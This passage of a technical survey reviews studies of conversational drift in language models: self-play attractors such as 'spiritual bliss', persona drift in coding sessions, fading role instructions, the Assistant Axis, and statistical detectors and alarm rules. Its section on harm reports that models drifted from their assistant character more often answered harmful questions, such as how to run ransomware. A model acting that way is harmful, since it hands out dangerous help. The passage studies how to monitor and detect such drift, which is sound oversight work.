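*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) looked for the bliss attractor in seven models, five of them from companies other than Anthropic. Each model held five self-play conversations of 60 messages. The system prompt gave the speakers complete freedom to explore any topic, and every conversation opened with "Hello!".

An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each finished conversation and assigned it one of six phases, from initialization to symbolic compression. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled overlapping windows of 14 messages to show when the phase changed. The researchers counted the last two phases, spiritual convergence and symbolic compression, as bliss. A conversation winding down into farewells can look like symbolic compression, so they accepted that label only if at least four consecutive windows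 before the final block of identical messages had reached phase 4 or higher.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the bliss phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. The attractor therefore occurs outside the Claude family, but not in every Claude model. The study used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in other experiments but not in the self-play.

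The six phases describe one kind of drift and fit other kinds badly. One of Grok's conversations ended with a series of messages that each began "Let's stay inside the flood docket" and described another hearing in an invented lawsuit. The judge placed it in phase 1, initialization, so a detector that raised an alarm at phase 5 would have missed one of the most obviously stuck conversations in the study.

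Lopez-Sola and colleagues argue that the bliss region reflects the dynamics of dialogue because models reach it from different starting points. But the main conversations shared one prompt and one greeting. In additional runs, DeepSeek reached the bliss region in all five conversations that opened with "Hello!" and in none of the three that opened with an arithmetic problem under the same prompt. This fits the amplification explanation if the arithmetic gave the speakers something to return to, and suggests that only some starting points lead to the attractor.

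### Other attractors, and loops between base models

The online catalogue of attractors whose files a reader compressed (see the previous section) covers more models but uses less formal methods. In each conversation, two copies of a model talked for 30 turns, and the catalogue's creator read the transcripts. GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and procedures, while Grok drifted into strings of excited jargon. The open model Olmo had no single dominant subject. Each model's pattern was roughly the same across five opening prompts, but all five told the model to talk about whatever it liked, so they are closer to one starting point than to five.

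A few runs with GPT-5.2 varied the starting instructions more. Asked to talk about climbing, the two copies discussed how gyms grade their routes and then got stuck exchanging the same two sentences. A system prompt that forbade frameworks and procedures delayed this kind of content, but by turn 22 the copies were building a decision system again. In three runs with both the climbing topic and the prohibition, the copies stayed on climbing but analysed each grip and foothold like a mechanical failure. GPT-5.2's attractor seems to be a way of treating subjects rather than a particular subject, so a detector that only checks whether the topic is still climbing would miss it.

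Training also changes attractors. At one late checkpoint of Olmo's training on example answers, all five conversations ended in word-for-word loops. The next training stage, which used preferences between answers, made the conversations much more varied.

In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) studied conversations between Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B. Both are base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as chatbots. The researchers started 50 conversations with sentences from novels, news, Wikipedia, scientific papers and GPT-4o. The models then took turns for 50 steps, and 35 of the conversations became repetitive.

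The set-up makes loops more likely than they would be in a chat. Each model saw only the other's latest output, so it had no record of how the conversation began. A limit of 50 tokens (word-pieces) per output also cut many passages short. In one example, a model lists local places it likes to visit, from the grocery store to the movie theater, until it reaches the limit, and the natural continuation is more of the list. A chatbot that sees the whole conversation and finishes its replies might loop less often, so the 70% should not serve as an estimate for real products.

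### Turning a map into a detector

The simplest detector built on such a map measures how close a reply is to a known end region. From recorded conversations, the builder computes the centre *c*_end of the drifted replies and the centre *c*_norm of the normal ones. The drift score of a new reply is then

‖*x*ₜ − *c*_norm‖² − ‖*x*ₜ − *c*_end‖².

If the squared distances are 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.5. A positive score means that the reply is closer to the end region. Using both distances is safer than using the distance to *c*_end alone, which would have made Gemini's final replies look more typical of Grok than Grok's own. But the detector recognises only attractors that somebody has already found, so one built for spiritual bliss would probably miss a conversation that drifts towards a flood lawsuit.

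Maiti and colleagues used a second approach, which needs no map. They computed the cosine distance between the embeddings of successive outputs and marked a conversation as converged when the distance stayed below a cutoff for three steps in a row. Of the four distances they tried, this one gave the clearest signal. The method would miss two speakers who alternate between two different messages, because each message differs from the one before. Also comparing each message with the one two steps earlier solves this. In a chat with a person, the detector should compare only the chatbot's replies with each other. Even then, ten questions about one tax form will get ten similar replies, so the baseline has to include such chats.

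The third option is to measure the variety of topics. A program assigns each reply to a topic, for example the one with the nearest centre in embedding space, and computes the entropy of the topics in a recent stretch:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of replies on topic *k*. Eight replies spread evenly over four topics have an entropy of 2 bits. If six of the eight are about one topic and two about another, it falls to 0.81, and if all eight are about one topic, it is 0. Low entropy within a single chat is no cause for alarm, because most people want to talk about one thing at a time. The measure is more useful across chats. If 100 conversations begin on 100 subjects and 40 of them are about lighthouses at turn 30, the entropy across conversations has fallen in a way that no single user's interests could explain. This reveals that an attractor exists but does not identify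 which of the 40 users simply wanted to discuss lighthouses.

Like the measures of repetition across turns, all three methods need a separate baseline for each stage of the conversation. In the debates Ko and Geiping studied, average agreement with the previous speaker rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, on a scale from −1 to 1. A detector that used the opening turns as its baseline would flag nearly every debate for increased agreement.

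### Testing on topics the map has not seen

The published maps mostly describe the conversations used to make them. Ko and Geiping fitted their principal components on the self-play replies and plotted the same replies. Their separation score does not use these components, but it does take its topic averages, centres and spreads from the replies it scores. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also mapped the same 2,065 messages they had used to fit their components. Maiti and colleagues chose their cutoffs by comparing them with runs they had labelled by hand. These methods are acceptable for describing data but not for judging a detector.

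The second component of the *Worldviews* map separates conversations that end in bliss from the rest, with a correlation of −0.77 from turn 20 on. But the model's identity accounts for 72% of that component's variation over the same turns. Because most models either reach bliss regularly or hardly ever do, the component may partly reflect the writing style of Gemini or Qwen. A better test would compare drifted and normal conversations by the same model.

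To test the program on unseen topics, the builder would set aside every debate on one topic, including all models, roles and repeated runs. The program would calculate each model's centre from the other 19 topics, then assign each final reply on the held-out topic to the model with the nearest centre. After repeating this for all 20 topics, the builder could report how often the program named the right model. With eight models, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The resulting error rate would replace a separation score that is hard to interpret.

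The topic average is the main obstacle. Ko and Geiping computed it from all replies on the topic, including later ones and those by other models, but no such collection exists when a user opens a chat about wedding speeches. The builder could instead give the model the user's opening request several times in new conversations and subtract the average of those answers. This removes much of the topic's effect on the score at the start, but the score will still rise if the user changes the subject.

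Splitting twenty topics into 12 for design, 4 for calibration and 4 for testing would leave only four independent topics for the final test, however many replies each debate contained. The test topics would also have to include stationary conversations.

### A formula for the moment of tipping

The detectors above react to a change that has already begun. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), by two physicists at George Washington University, presents a formula meant to predict the change. Townsend (2026), in *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad*, and other journalists reported on the formula in October 2026.

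The formula treats each output as a choice between two regions in the model's internal space, one for desirable answers, with centre B, and one for undesirable answers, with centre D. It also reduces the model's many attention heads, the parts that decide how much weight each earlier word receives, to a single one, and assumes that the model picks words with little randomness. For a prompt A to which the model at first responds well, the number of good outputs before the switch is

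*n*\* = (A·B − A·D) e^(A·B/*T*) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B/*T*)],

rounded up, where *T* is a constant that depends on the size of the attention head. For a longer conversation, the numerator becomes a sum over everything said so far.

Suppose A = (0.4, −0.6), B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and *T* = 1. Then A·B is 0.32 and A·D is 0.06, so the prompt favours the good answer. But B·D is 0.72 and B·B is 0.64, so each good output added to the context pushes the model slightly towards the bad region. The formula gives 2.36, so the model should switch after three good outputs. If B·D were smaller than B·B, good outputs would reinforce each other and the model would not switch.

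This delayed switch depends on the lengths of the vectors, because B·D can exceed B·B only if D is longer than B. Many embedding-based detectors first scale every vector to length 1, so B·B is 1 and B·D cannot be larger. The formula therefore needs the model's raw internal values, which outsiders cannot obtain for ChatGPT or Claude.

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. They represented each region by the average of six phrases. Excluding controls, there were 18 combinations of model and prompt. The formula was right in 16, and a rule that always predicts an immediate switch was right in 13. An advantage of three cases is small, especially as the 18 combinations involve only three prompts. Only two of the 18 produced text that never turned bad. Both contained a negation, such as "The Earth is not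 flat", and the measure based on internal values counted both as bad. Two normal cases are too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports 19 correct predictions out of 21, on seven small, older models, for the version published in the journal *Patterns*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reports 18 out of 19 for cases of tipping. Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, said in Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* that reducing a huge system to one component is like explaining a car by its spark plug. He also objected that the formula leaves out safety training, according to UA.News' *Physicists propose formula for detecting undesirable AI responses*. Johnson replied that the tested models work on the same principles as advanced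 ones and included some with billions of parameters.

Two follow-up papers address part of this criticism. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) recalculates the forecast at every turn and finds that adding the other parts of a standard transformer block moves the switch by only about one step. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) compares a version of the theory with models of up to 12 billion parameters, but that version still ignores word order and assumes one attention head per layer. Even if the formula holds for larger models, someone has to define the good and bad regions beforehand, so it could not have discovered the spiritual bliss attractor, only forecast a slide into it once the builder had supplied examples.

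### From self-play to conversations with people

Self-play is good at revealing tendencies that are hard to see in ordinary use. It produces long conversations quickly, and comparing several models under the same prompt can show which of them share a tendency. It also supplies examples of drift for a detector's design set that would take a long time to find among real chats.

Conversations between two copies of a model don't show how often the drift occurs with people. The copies have the same biases, and neither brings in news, gets bored or has other commitments. The experiments also force them to continue. Claude Opus 4 ended its conversations with itself at turn 7 on average when Anthropic allowed it to, so much of a 30-turn conversation happens after the model would have stopped. Forcing the models to continue partly explains the repeated farewells that are common in the catalogue.

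The same system card allows a rough comparison with real use. A screening program searched 250,000 conversations between users and an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found signs of extreme happiness in 1,787. Of these, 3.87% (about 69 conversations, or 0.03% of the total) involved philosophical talk about consciousness. The program was not designed to detect the bliss attractor and may have missed cases, but this rate is far below the 90% found in self-play.

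Giving one copy the role of a user brings self-play somewhat closer to a real chat. In the catalogue, one such Grok conversation began with a spreadsheet problem and still ended in excited fragments about fantasy football, video games and beer. But Grok also played the user, so both sides tended toward the same topics. Real users vary much more, and the debates between different models suggest that the partner strongly affects where a conversation ends. Some people will steer the chatbot back to their spreadsheet, while others may encourage it as a second copy would, as in the spirals between chatbots and users. A builder who takes examples of drift from self-play therefore still has to set the detector's threshold using conversations with people.

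## Changes of style and role in experiments with matched controls

In self-play, the length of a conversation, its subject and the partner's words all change together, so it is hard to tell which of them altered a model's style. Experiments with matched controls hold some of these constant and vary the rest.

### Asking a question on a copy

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, tested whether long coding sessions change how a model talks about itself. In such a session, a chatbot edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, sometimes for thousands of steps. The researchers measured the model's style at a chosen step as follows:

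1. They copied the context of a recorded session up to that step.
2. At the end of the copy, they asked the model to set the coding aside and answer a fixed question, such as what its favourite programming language is.
3. They kept the answer and threw the copy away, so the question could not affect later steps.
4. They asked the same question after a filler text of meaningless placeholder words, with the same length and the same pattern of turns.
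5. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored both answers from 0 to 3 without knowing which was which.

Answers scored 3 if the model denied having personal preferences, as assistants typically do, and 0 if it made unqualified personal claims. After filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that it had no favourites "in the way humans do", but after part of a real session it picked Python because "the feedback loop is instant".

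The drift gap at step *t* is the average difference between the two scores:

gap(*t*) = average over all questions of (score after filler − score after the real session).

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after one real session, a gap of 0.83. The main results use five questions about coding, for example whether the model ever gets tired of helping with bugs. Questions with one right answer, such as the capital of France, produced no gap in 21 of 22 models.

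The size of the gap depends heavily on the control. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 0.20 against meaningless filler but 0.68 against an empty context. Most of the difference between a fresh chat and a long session therefore seems to appear with filler too. A detector that uses the first reply of a new chat as its baseline would register all 0.68 points and could not separate the effects of length and content.

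### Six features that need no judge

To check that the gap was not an artefact of the judge, Ding and colleagues also used a simple program to compute six features of each answer. The table shows these features for two invented answers.

| Feature | "I'd say Python. The feedback loop is quick." | "I don't have a favourite language, but Python is easy to learn." |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging phrases per 100 characters | 0 | 1.6 |
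| Personal phrases per 100 characters | 2.3 | 0 |
| Commits to a named thing (1 = yes) | 1 | 0 |
| Dashes | 0 | 0 |
| Blank lines | 0 | 0 |
| Length (log₁₀ of characters) | 1.63 | 1.80 |

The researchers used one fixed list to identify hedging phrases, such as "I don't have" and "as an AI", and another to identify personal phrases, such as "I love" and "I'd say". An answer counted as committing if it named something from a third list, such as Python or chess, and contained a personal phrase but no hedging phrase. The researchers then found the direction along which 600 answers varied most. This direction accounted for 35% of the variation, and the judge more often scored answers far along it as drifted.

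This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because both measures rest on the same idea of drift. The judge's instructions reserve the lowest score for a personal claim without a hedge, and three of the six features count personal claims and hedges. The agreement does show that the judge applied its instructions. The word lists also have gaps. For example, "Haskell, every time" is an unhedged personal claim, but it contains no listed phrase, and "Haskell" is not listed either.

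### One session, then 57

In the comparison of models, Ding and colleagues used a single session with 1,242 user turns and measured the gap at 12 points. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, the average gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for Haiku 4.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 120B. Kimi K2.6 had a gap of 1.00 but was tested at only one point. Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither a model's developer nor its use of reasoning before answering predicted the size of the gap.

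Claude wrote the assistant's side of this session, so for models from other companies the experiment measured how far they pick up another model's manner rather than how they drift through their own words. A small gap also does not always mean a steady style. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so it already gave personal answers in the control and its score had little room to fall.

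The larger collection contains 57 sessions, with 12,210 user turns, that 29 people donated from their own work. The sessions come from two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and most are software projects. Sonnet 5's average gap across them was 0.165. On smaller samples, the gap was 0.62 for Haiku 4.5, 0.49 for GPT-5.5 and 0.04 for Opus 4.8. The gaps for three later models varied even more, from 0.01 for GPT-6 to 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 1.20 for Opus 5. A builder therefore cannot assume that a new model will drift less than its predecessor, or even by a similar amount.

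The gap also appears early. With 25 answers per condition, Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after the first message of the session. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap at step 5 but one of 0.68 at step 25, and Opus 4.1 never developed one. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through each session, and then declined slightly.

Detectors that use the opening turns as their baseline can miss a shift this early. If the shift is complete by step 25 and the baseline covers the first 50 steps, every later reply looks normal. The detector for the simulated student with ADHD has the same weakness, because it compared later ratings with the first. As Leins and colleagues acknowledge, such a baseline measures whether the model stays as it began. If the model plays the student badly from the start, the reminders preserve the bad performance.

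### What the other controls imply about the cause

Filler differs from a real session in almost everything except length and layout. To narrow down the cause, Ding and colleagues also asked their questions after shuffled session content and after content from an unrelated session. Both shifted the answers about as much as the real session did. Their effects differed from the real session's by 0.018 and 0.013 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

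Shuffling did not weaken the shift, as it should have if each reply had pushed the next a little further. Another project reproduced the shift, so it did not depend on the original project. The remaining explanation is that real working material of any kind makes these models answer more personally. A gap after a single message also supports this, because the model has not yet written anything that could influence its answer.

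Two other results suggest that recent text has a large effect. In 42 of the sessions, the coding tool had replaced older parts of the context with summaries, 169 times in total. These replacements changed the gap by only −0.03 on average, so removing old text did not restore the original style. But a short exchange about converting units, inserted just before the question in some runs and roughly 100 messages earlier in others, raised Sonnet 5's average score across all these runs from 1.54 to 2.00. A reminder that the model is an AI without preferences raised it to 2.91, though this reminder practically specifies the answers that the judge scores highly.

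The controls do not show which part of the working material matters. It could be the programmer's casual tone, the earlier assistant replies or the technical content. Replacing every assistant reply in the copy with a neutral word, as Li, Li and colleagues did with "Acknowledged", would separate the effect of the replies from that of the tone and technical content.

### When judges disagree

Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 score 190 answers that Sonnet 4.6 had already scored. The two judges gave the same score to 61.1% of them and differed by at most one point on 93.7%. Some of this agreement is luck, since two judges who both give many 2s will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

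κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here kappa was 0.42, which implies a chance agreement of about 33%. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so 0.42 is moderate. It measures agreement between two judges at one late point in one session.

Judges that agree only moderately on single answers can still give a reliable average. In a repeat with 250 answers from Haiku 4.5, the judges agreed exactly on only 55%, but one found a gap of 0.90 and the other 0.82. If one judge is stricter, it is stricter in both conditions, so the difference cancels out of the gap. An earlier check with five answers per condition had given gaps of 0.80 and −0.20 for the same model, partly because some of GPT-5's output was cut off.

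The DeepSeek V3 results, however, show that judges can agree on a misleading result. With five answers per condition, both judges found a gap of −1.00, but this came from too few answers and a faulty connection to the model. With 125 answers per condition, they found gaps of 0.44 and 0.54.

When the true effect is small, the choice of judge can decide whether a model appears to drift at all. Five judges from different model families scored Sonnet 5's answers from the large collection, and their average gaps ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. The order of the models was more stable, as every judge placed Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. A builder can use such scores to compare models, but a threshold set with one judge can't be used with another.

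Judges have particular trouble scoring single turns, which a detector needs them to do. *CoMPASS* (2026) contains 800 conversations in which simulated users push a chatbot towards a one-sided personal attachment. When two judges' scores were averaged over whole conversations, their rank correlations were 0.62 to 0.75 on three scales, but the judges agreed less on individual turns. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, dropped its turn-by-turn drift ratings because agreement (κ) was only about 0.03 to 0.05.

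A third comparison, in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), checked an LLM judge against human annotators. The annotators marked 30 turns in which a voice assistant for older adults strayed from the purpose of the session. The LLM marked 15 of these and no others, so it raised no false alarms but missed half of the strayed turns. Averaging over several turns makes judges more reliable but delays detection.

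### Sarcastic and cold roles that fade

A model's behaviour without a role can also serve as the control. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, had DeepSeek-V3 write the user's side of 100 conversations of 100 turns each, about entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. Three models each answered these fixed messages once without special instructions, once as a sarcastic adviser who mocks the user but gives sound advice, and once as a cold adviser who talks like a machine. An LLM judge rated all 90,000 replies from 1 to 7 on five qualities.

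For each user message, the distance from the default is

*D* = |rating with the role − rating without the role|.

The researchers averaged the difference between the two runs over the qualities that each role should change: harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness for the sarcastic role, and empathy and human-likeness for the cold role. The user's messages are identical in both runs, so a change of subject at turn 60 affects both and should mostly cancel out.

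| Model | Sarcastic role, early → late | Cold role, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 → 1.12 | 2.61 → 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 | 2.97 → 2.51 |

Two of the three models lost more than half of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. All three became less distant in the cold role but kept most of that distance. Both roles faded faster in finance, medicine and mental health than in entertainment.

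The judging procedure could have produced some of this. Before rating a reply, the judge saw three examples with human ratings, chosen to match the reply's role, subject and stage (early, middle or late). The examples came from a trial run with DeepSeek-V3. If sarcasm had faded in that run, the late examples would have had milder ratings, which could have led the judge to rate late replies more mildly whatever they contained. Gemini's results make this less likely, because its late replies were judged with examples chosen in the same way and still received high ratings. Rating the same replies again with examples from a different stage would test this directly.

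DeepSeek-V3 judged the replies, wrote the user's messages and was one of the tested models. On new replies, its ratings of harm, emotion, inappropriateness and empathy correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with the average ratings of five people. For human-likeness, the correlation was only 0.54 and the average error was 2 points on the seven-point scale. Human-likeness makes up half of the cold role's distance, so the rise in empathy of 0.48 to 0.82 points is the better evidence that the cold role fades.

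The software also dropped the oldest turns once a conversation became long. Late in the conversation, a model's context no longer included its first and most sarcastic replies, which it may have been imitating. A chatbot that keeps the whole conversation in its context might stay in the role longer.

### Answers from before the conversation

*SPASM* avoids the problem of early onset by taking its baseline before the first turn. A model playing a client with an invented background answers questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation, then answers them again at intervals during the conversation. The drift score is the cosine distance between the baseline answer and the later one.

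The researchers used cosine distance to compare the standard speaker labels with new ones that marked each message as the model's own or its partner's. When GPT-4o-mini played both sides, the new labels reduced the average distance by only 0.024 to 0.042, depending on the question. Human readers of conversations between the same models found that a speaker had slipped into its partner's role in 82% of conversations with the standard labels and in none with the new ones. Either cosine distance is barely affected by this failure, or very small distances matter. In both cases, someone building a detector cannot judge from the size of a cosine distance whether readers would notice anything.

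An LLM judge looking for the same failure did worse than the human readers. With the new labels, it flagged 7.2% of the GPT-4o-mini conversations and up to 24% for other pairs of models, although the readers found no cases.

A baseline from before the conversation has its own weakness, because a high drift score can mean that the conversation went well. For example, a client who starts out anxious about a debt should be less anxious at turn 15 if the adviser has helped to arrange a payment plan.

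Some studies replace open questions with a psychological questionnaire. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a model playing a student with ADHD filled in a questionnaire about itself after 3, 6 and 9 turns, each time in a copy of the conversation. Three LLM judges, which had no access to the model's instructions, rated the same parts of the conversation.

Questionnaire scores and outside ratings can change in opposite directions. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) compared the two for five models in nine-exchange conversations on neutral subjects. The questionnaires showed a slight increase in symptoms for four of the five. Outside ratings also rose for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek, but they fell from one stretch to the next for GPT 5.4. Detectors based on the questionnaire and on outside ratings would therefore have reported opposite changes in GPT 5.4.

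Either could be wrong. A model may describe itself as more ill on a questionnaire while showing fewer signs of illness in conversation, since the two are different tasks. Questionnaire scores can also shift considerably when the questions are reordered, according to *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, which tested 25 open models. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reduces this noise by giving the questionnaire five times in different orders and taking the median. A detector that gives it only once per checkpoint could easily mistake the noise for drift.

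### A second view from inside the model

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. *The Assistant Axis* uses them to measure how far a model is from its usual assistant character. The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their average activations in each role. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the average of ordinary assistant replies. The result is a direction *v*, the Assistant Axis. The position of a new reply with average activations *h* is its projection on this direction:

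position = (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖.

If *v* were (0.8, 0.6), a reply with *h* = (3, 1) would be at position 3.0, and a reply with *h* = (1, 2) would be at position 2.0, further from the assistant end.

The contrast described earlier, with coding and writing near the assistant end and therapy and philosophy far from it, comes from conversations of up to 15 turns. Qwen, for example, had 100 conversations per subject with GPT-5 playing the user. The pattern was the same for all three models tested and with each of the three models that played the user.

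The researchers also predicted the position of each reply from the embedding of the user's latest message alone. This explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe what being an AI feels like moved them away. As in the coding sessions, much of what looks like gradual drift may be a response to recent text. The difference between the actual and predicted positions would therefore make a better drift score than the raw position, because it would exclude the part that the latest message explains.

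There is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour. Pushing activations towards the assistant end made models give fewer harmful answers to prompts that asked them to play a harmful character. Preventing activations from falling below a typical level cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing scores on tests of ability.

But the axis does not capture every change of style. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end after a coding session. Its position on the axis recovered as intended, but the judged score of its answers fell by 0.24. They had also found personal answers after coding, even though coding had produced little movement along the axis. The two experiments used different conversations and questions, so their results do not strictly conflict, but a detector builder cannot substitute one measure for the other.

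Pan (2026), in *Conversational Context Classification*, used hidden states differently, with a one-class support vector machine. This program learns only from normal examples and draws a boundary around them. In its standard form, it scores a new hidden state *h* as

*f*(*h*) = Σ αᵢ *K*(*h*ᵢ, *h*) − ρ,

where *K* measures the similarity to a normal example *h*ᵢ, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ. A low score means that *h* resembles few of the normal examples. The appeal for drift detection is that the builder does not have to know in advance what drift will look like.

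For each topic, Pan used only 20 normal prompts for training, 20 mixed prompts to set the threshold and another 20 mixed prompts for the final test, on two models with 3 billion parameters. The test prompts were single questions, such as one about a component of neural networks and one about the recipe for a margarita. The method separated normal prompts from the others well at some layers. But only ten of the test prompts were normal, so even if none of them set off an alarm, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Detecting a change of topic is also much easier than detecting that an answer on the same topic has become chattier.

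Anyone with the chatbot's answers can count phrases, but only the model's developer or people running an open model can measure hidden states.

| Measure | Access needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Six text features | Answers to the fixed questions | Coding sessions |
| Judged answers on a copy (Ding and colleagues) | Full context, the model and a judge | 57 coding sessions |
| Distance from the default (Reani and colleagues) | A second run without the role, and a judge | 90,000 replies to scripted users |
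| Cosine distance (*SPASM*) | Answers from before the conversation, and an embedding program | 150 simulated conversations per model and labelling method |
| Position on the Assistant Axis | Hidden states and recordings of many roles | Simulated conversations of up to 15 turns |
| One-class classification (Pan) | Hidden states and normal examples | 20 single prompts per topic |

### When the user asked for the new style

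Suppose a user writes at turn 12, "Drop the formal tone and talk to me like a friend." The replies become shorter and warmer, with phrases like "I'd say" and "I love". Most of the measures in the table would correctly register this change, but the chatbot is doing what the user asked.

Detection is harder in the opposite case, when a model drifts back towards its default behaviour. This happened in the experiment by Reani and colleagues as the model failed to keep up a sarcastic role. A detector with ordinary assistant replies as its baseline would have given its highest scores early on, while the model was following its instructions, and lower scores as it stopped. Only a baseline taken from the requested style would have revealed the failure. The detector therefore needs a new baseline from the point when a user or an operator asks for a style. As with topics, the builder can obtain one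 by repeating the request in new conversations.

Alternatively, the judge can take the request into account. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model remembers information about a user, and tells its judge not to penalise a change if the conversation clearly shows that the user's preference has changed. The judge must then read the conversation, which may distract it. Requests are also often implicit. If a user starts writing in slang without asking the chatbot to do the same, people may reasonably disagree about whether it should.

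With many conversations, a builder can hold the mix of user behaviour constant by calculation. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, found that GPT-4.1's replies to vulnerable users changed over four weeks, with fewer probing questions. To check whether the users had changed instead, the researchers sorted their messages by emotional state and gave each state the same weight in every week:

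adjusted rate in week *w* = Σ (share of state *s* in week 1) × (rate of the behaviour in state *s* in week *w*).

The change remained. It took place across weeks rather than within one conversation, but the same calculation works with turns in place of weeks. The calculation cannot correct for differences within a state, for instance if users who are all labelled as lonely reveal more about themselves over time.

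### Agreement between measures and harm

A judge, a list of phrases and an internal signal can all detect the same change because they respond to the same harmless feature, so their agreement does not by itself show that something harmful is happening. For example, if two drift scores each have a correlation of 0.8 with informality and their errors are independent, their correlation with each other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if informality has nothing to do with harm.

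Different measures can also miss the same harmful change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) studies models changed mostly by additional training, not within a conversation. A classifier and an LLM judge largely agreed, and a second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first. But when 75% of the training examples were harmful and the model reasoned before answering, both the classifier and the LLM judge detected almost no change.

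In the role experiment, harm ratings for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini even fell by almost 1.9 points on the seven-point scale as the models drifted away from sarcasm. Losing the cold role has no such benefit, and it concerns Reani and colleagues more because some users have good reasons to want an impersonal adviser on medical or financial questions.

The effects in coding sessions were mixed too. At one late point, when Ding and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.6 for a single command without any explanation, its output was 13.8 times as long after the real session as after filler, which could break a program that expects one line. When they asked for an exact piece of text, the length did not change. When models continued the coding task itself, the real session helped them choose the right file names and settings, because it contained that information.

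*The Assistant Axis* provides the most direct evidence of a link to harm. The researchers gave Qwen 3 32B and the other models a role and an unrelated question, recorded where the answer fell on the axis, and then asked harmful questions, such as how to run a ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the models answered the harmful questions. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, which corresponds to 15 to 27% of the variation between the first turns. Answers near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Far from that end, the role mattered more than the distance. An angel and a demon were about equally far away, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The researchers assigned these roles in a single step, so the correlation may differ for a chatbot that drifts away over 30 turns.

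To test whether a drift score tracks harm, a builder needs harm labels from people who have not seen the score. The builder can then compute the score's AUC against those labels, comparing only conversations on the same subject. Therapy conversations produce more movement along the axis than coding conversations and also offer more opportunities for harm. If the test included both, a score that only separated therapy from coding would achieve a good AUC without distinguishing dangerous therapy conversations from safe ones.

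## What statistical theory says about setting an alarm

A drift score gives one number per turn, so even if it tracks harm well, the builder still needs a rule for when those numbers should trigger an alarm. Engineers developed most of the usual rules in factories, to detect when a machine starts producing faulty parts.

### From scores to an alarm

The rules are easiest to compare on a standardised score. If normal drift scores have a mean of μ₀ and a standard deviation of σ₀ (roughly, their typical distance from the mean), the standardised score at turn *t* is

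*y*ₜ = (*x*ₜ − μ₀) / σ₀,

where *x*ₜ is the drift score. A value of 2 means that the score is two standard deviations above normal.

The simplest rule raises an alarm when *y*ₜ exceeds a fixed threshold, usually 3. It uses only the latest turn, so it catches a large jump quickly but tends to miss a small, lasting change.

Averaging the last *W* turns makes small changes easier to detect. The mean of *W* independent normal scores has a standard deviation of 1/√*W*, so the threshold can fall from 3 to 3/√*W*, or 1.34 for five turns. However, averaging delays the alarm, because just after a change most of the window still consists of normal turns.

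An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent turns more weight and has no sharp cut-off:

*z*ₜ = λ*y*ₜ + (1 − λ)*z*ₜ₋₁, with *z*₀ = 0.

If λ is 0.2, the latest turn has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. The threshold is *L*√(λ/(2 − λ)), though it is slightly lower in the first few turns. With the common choice *L* = 2.938, it is 0.98.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up how far each score exceeds an allowance *k*:

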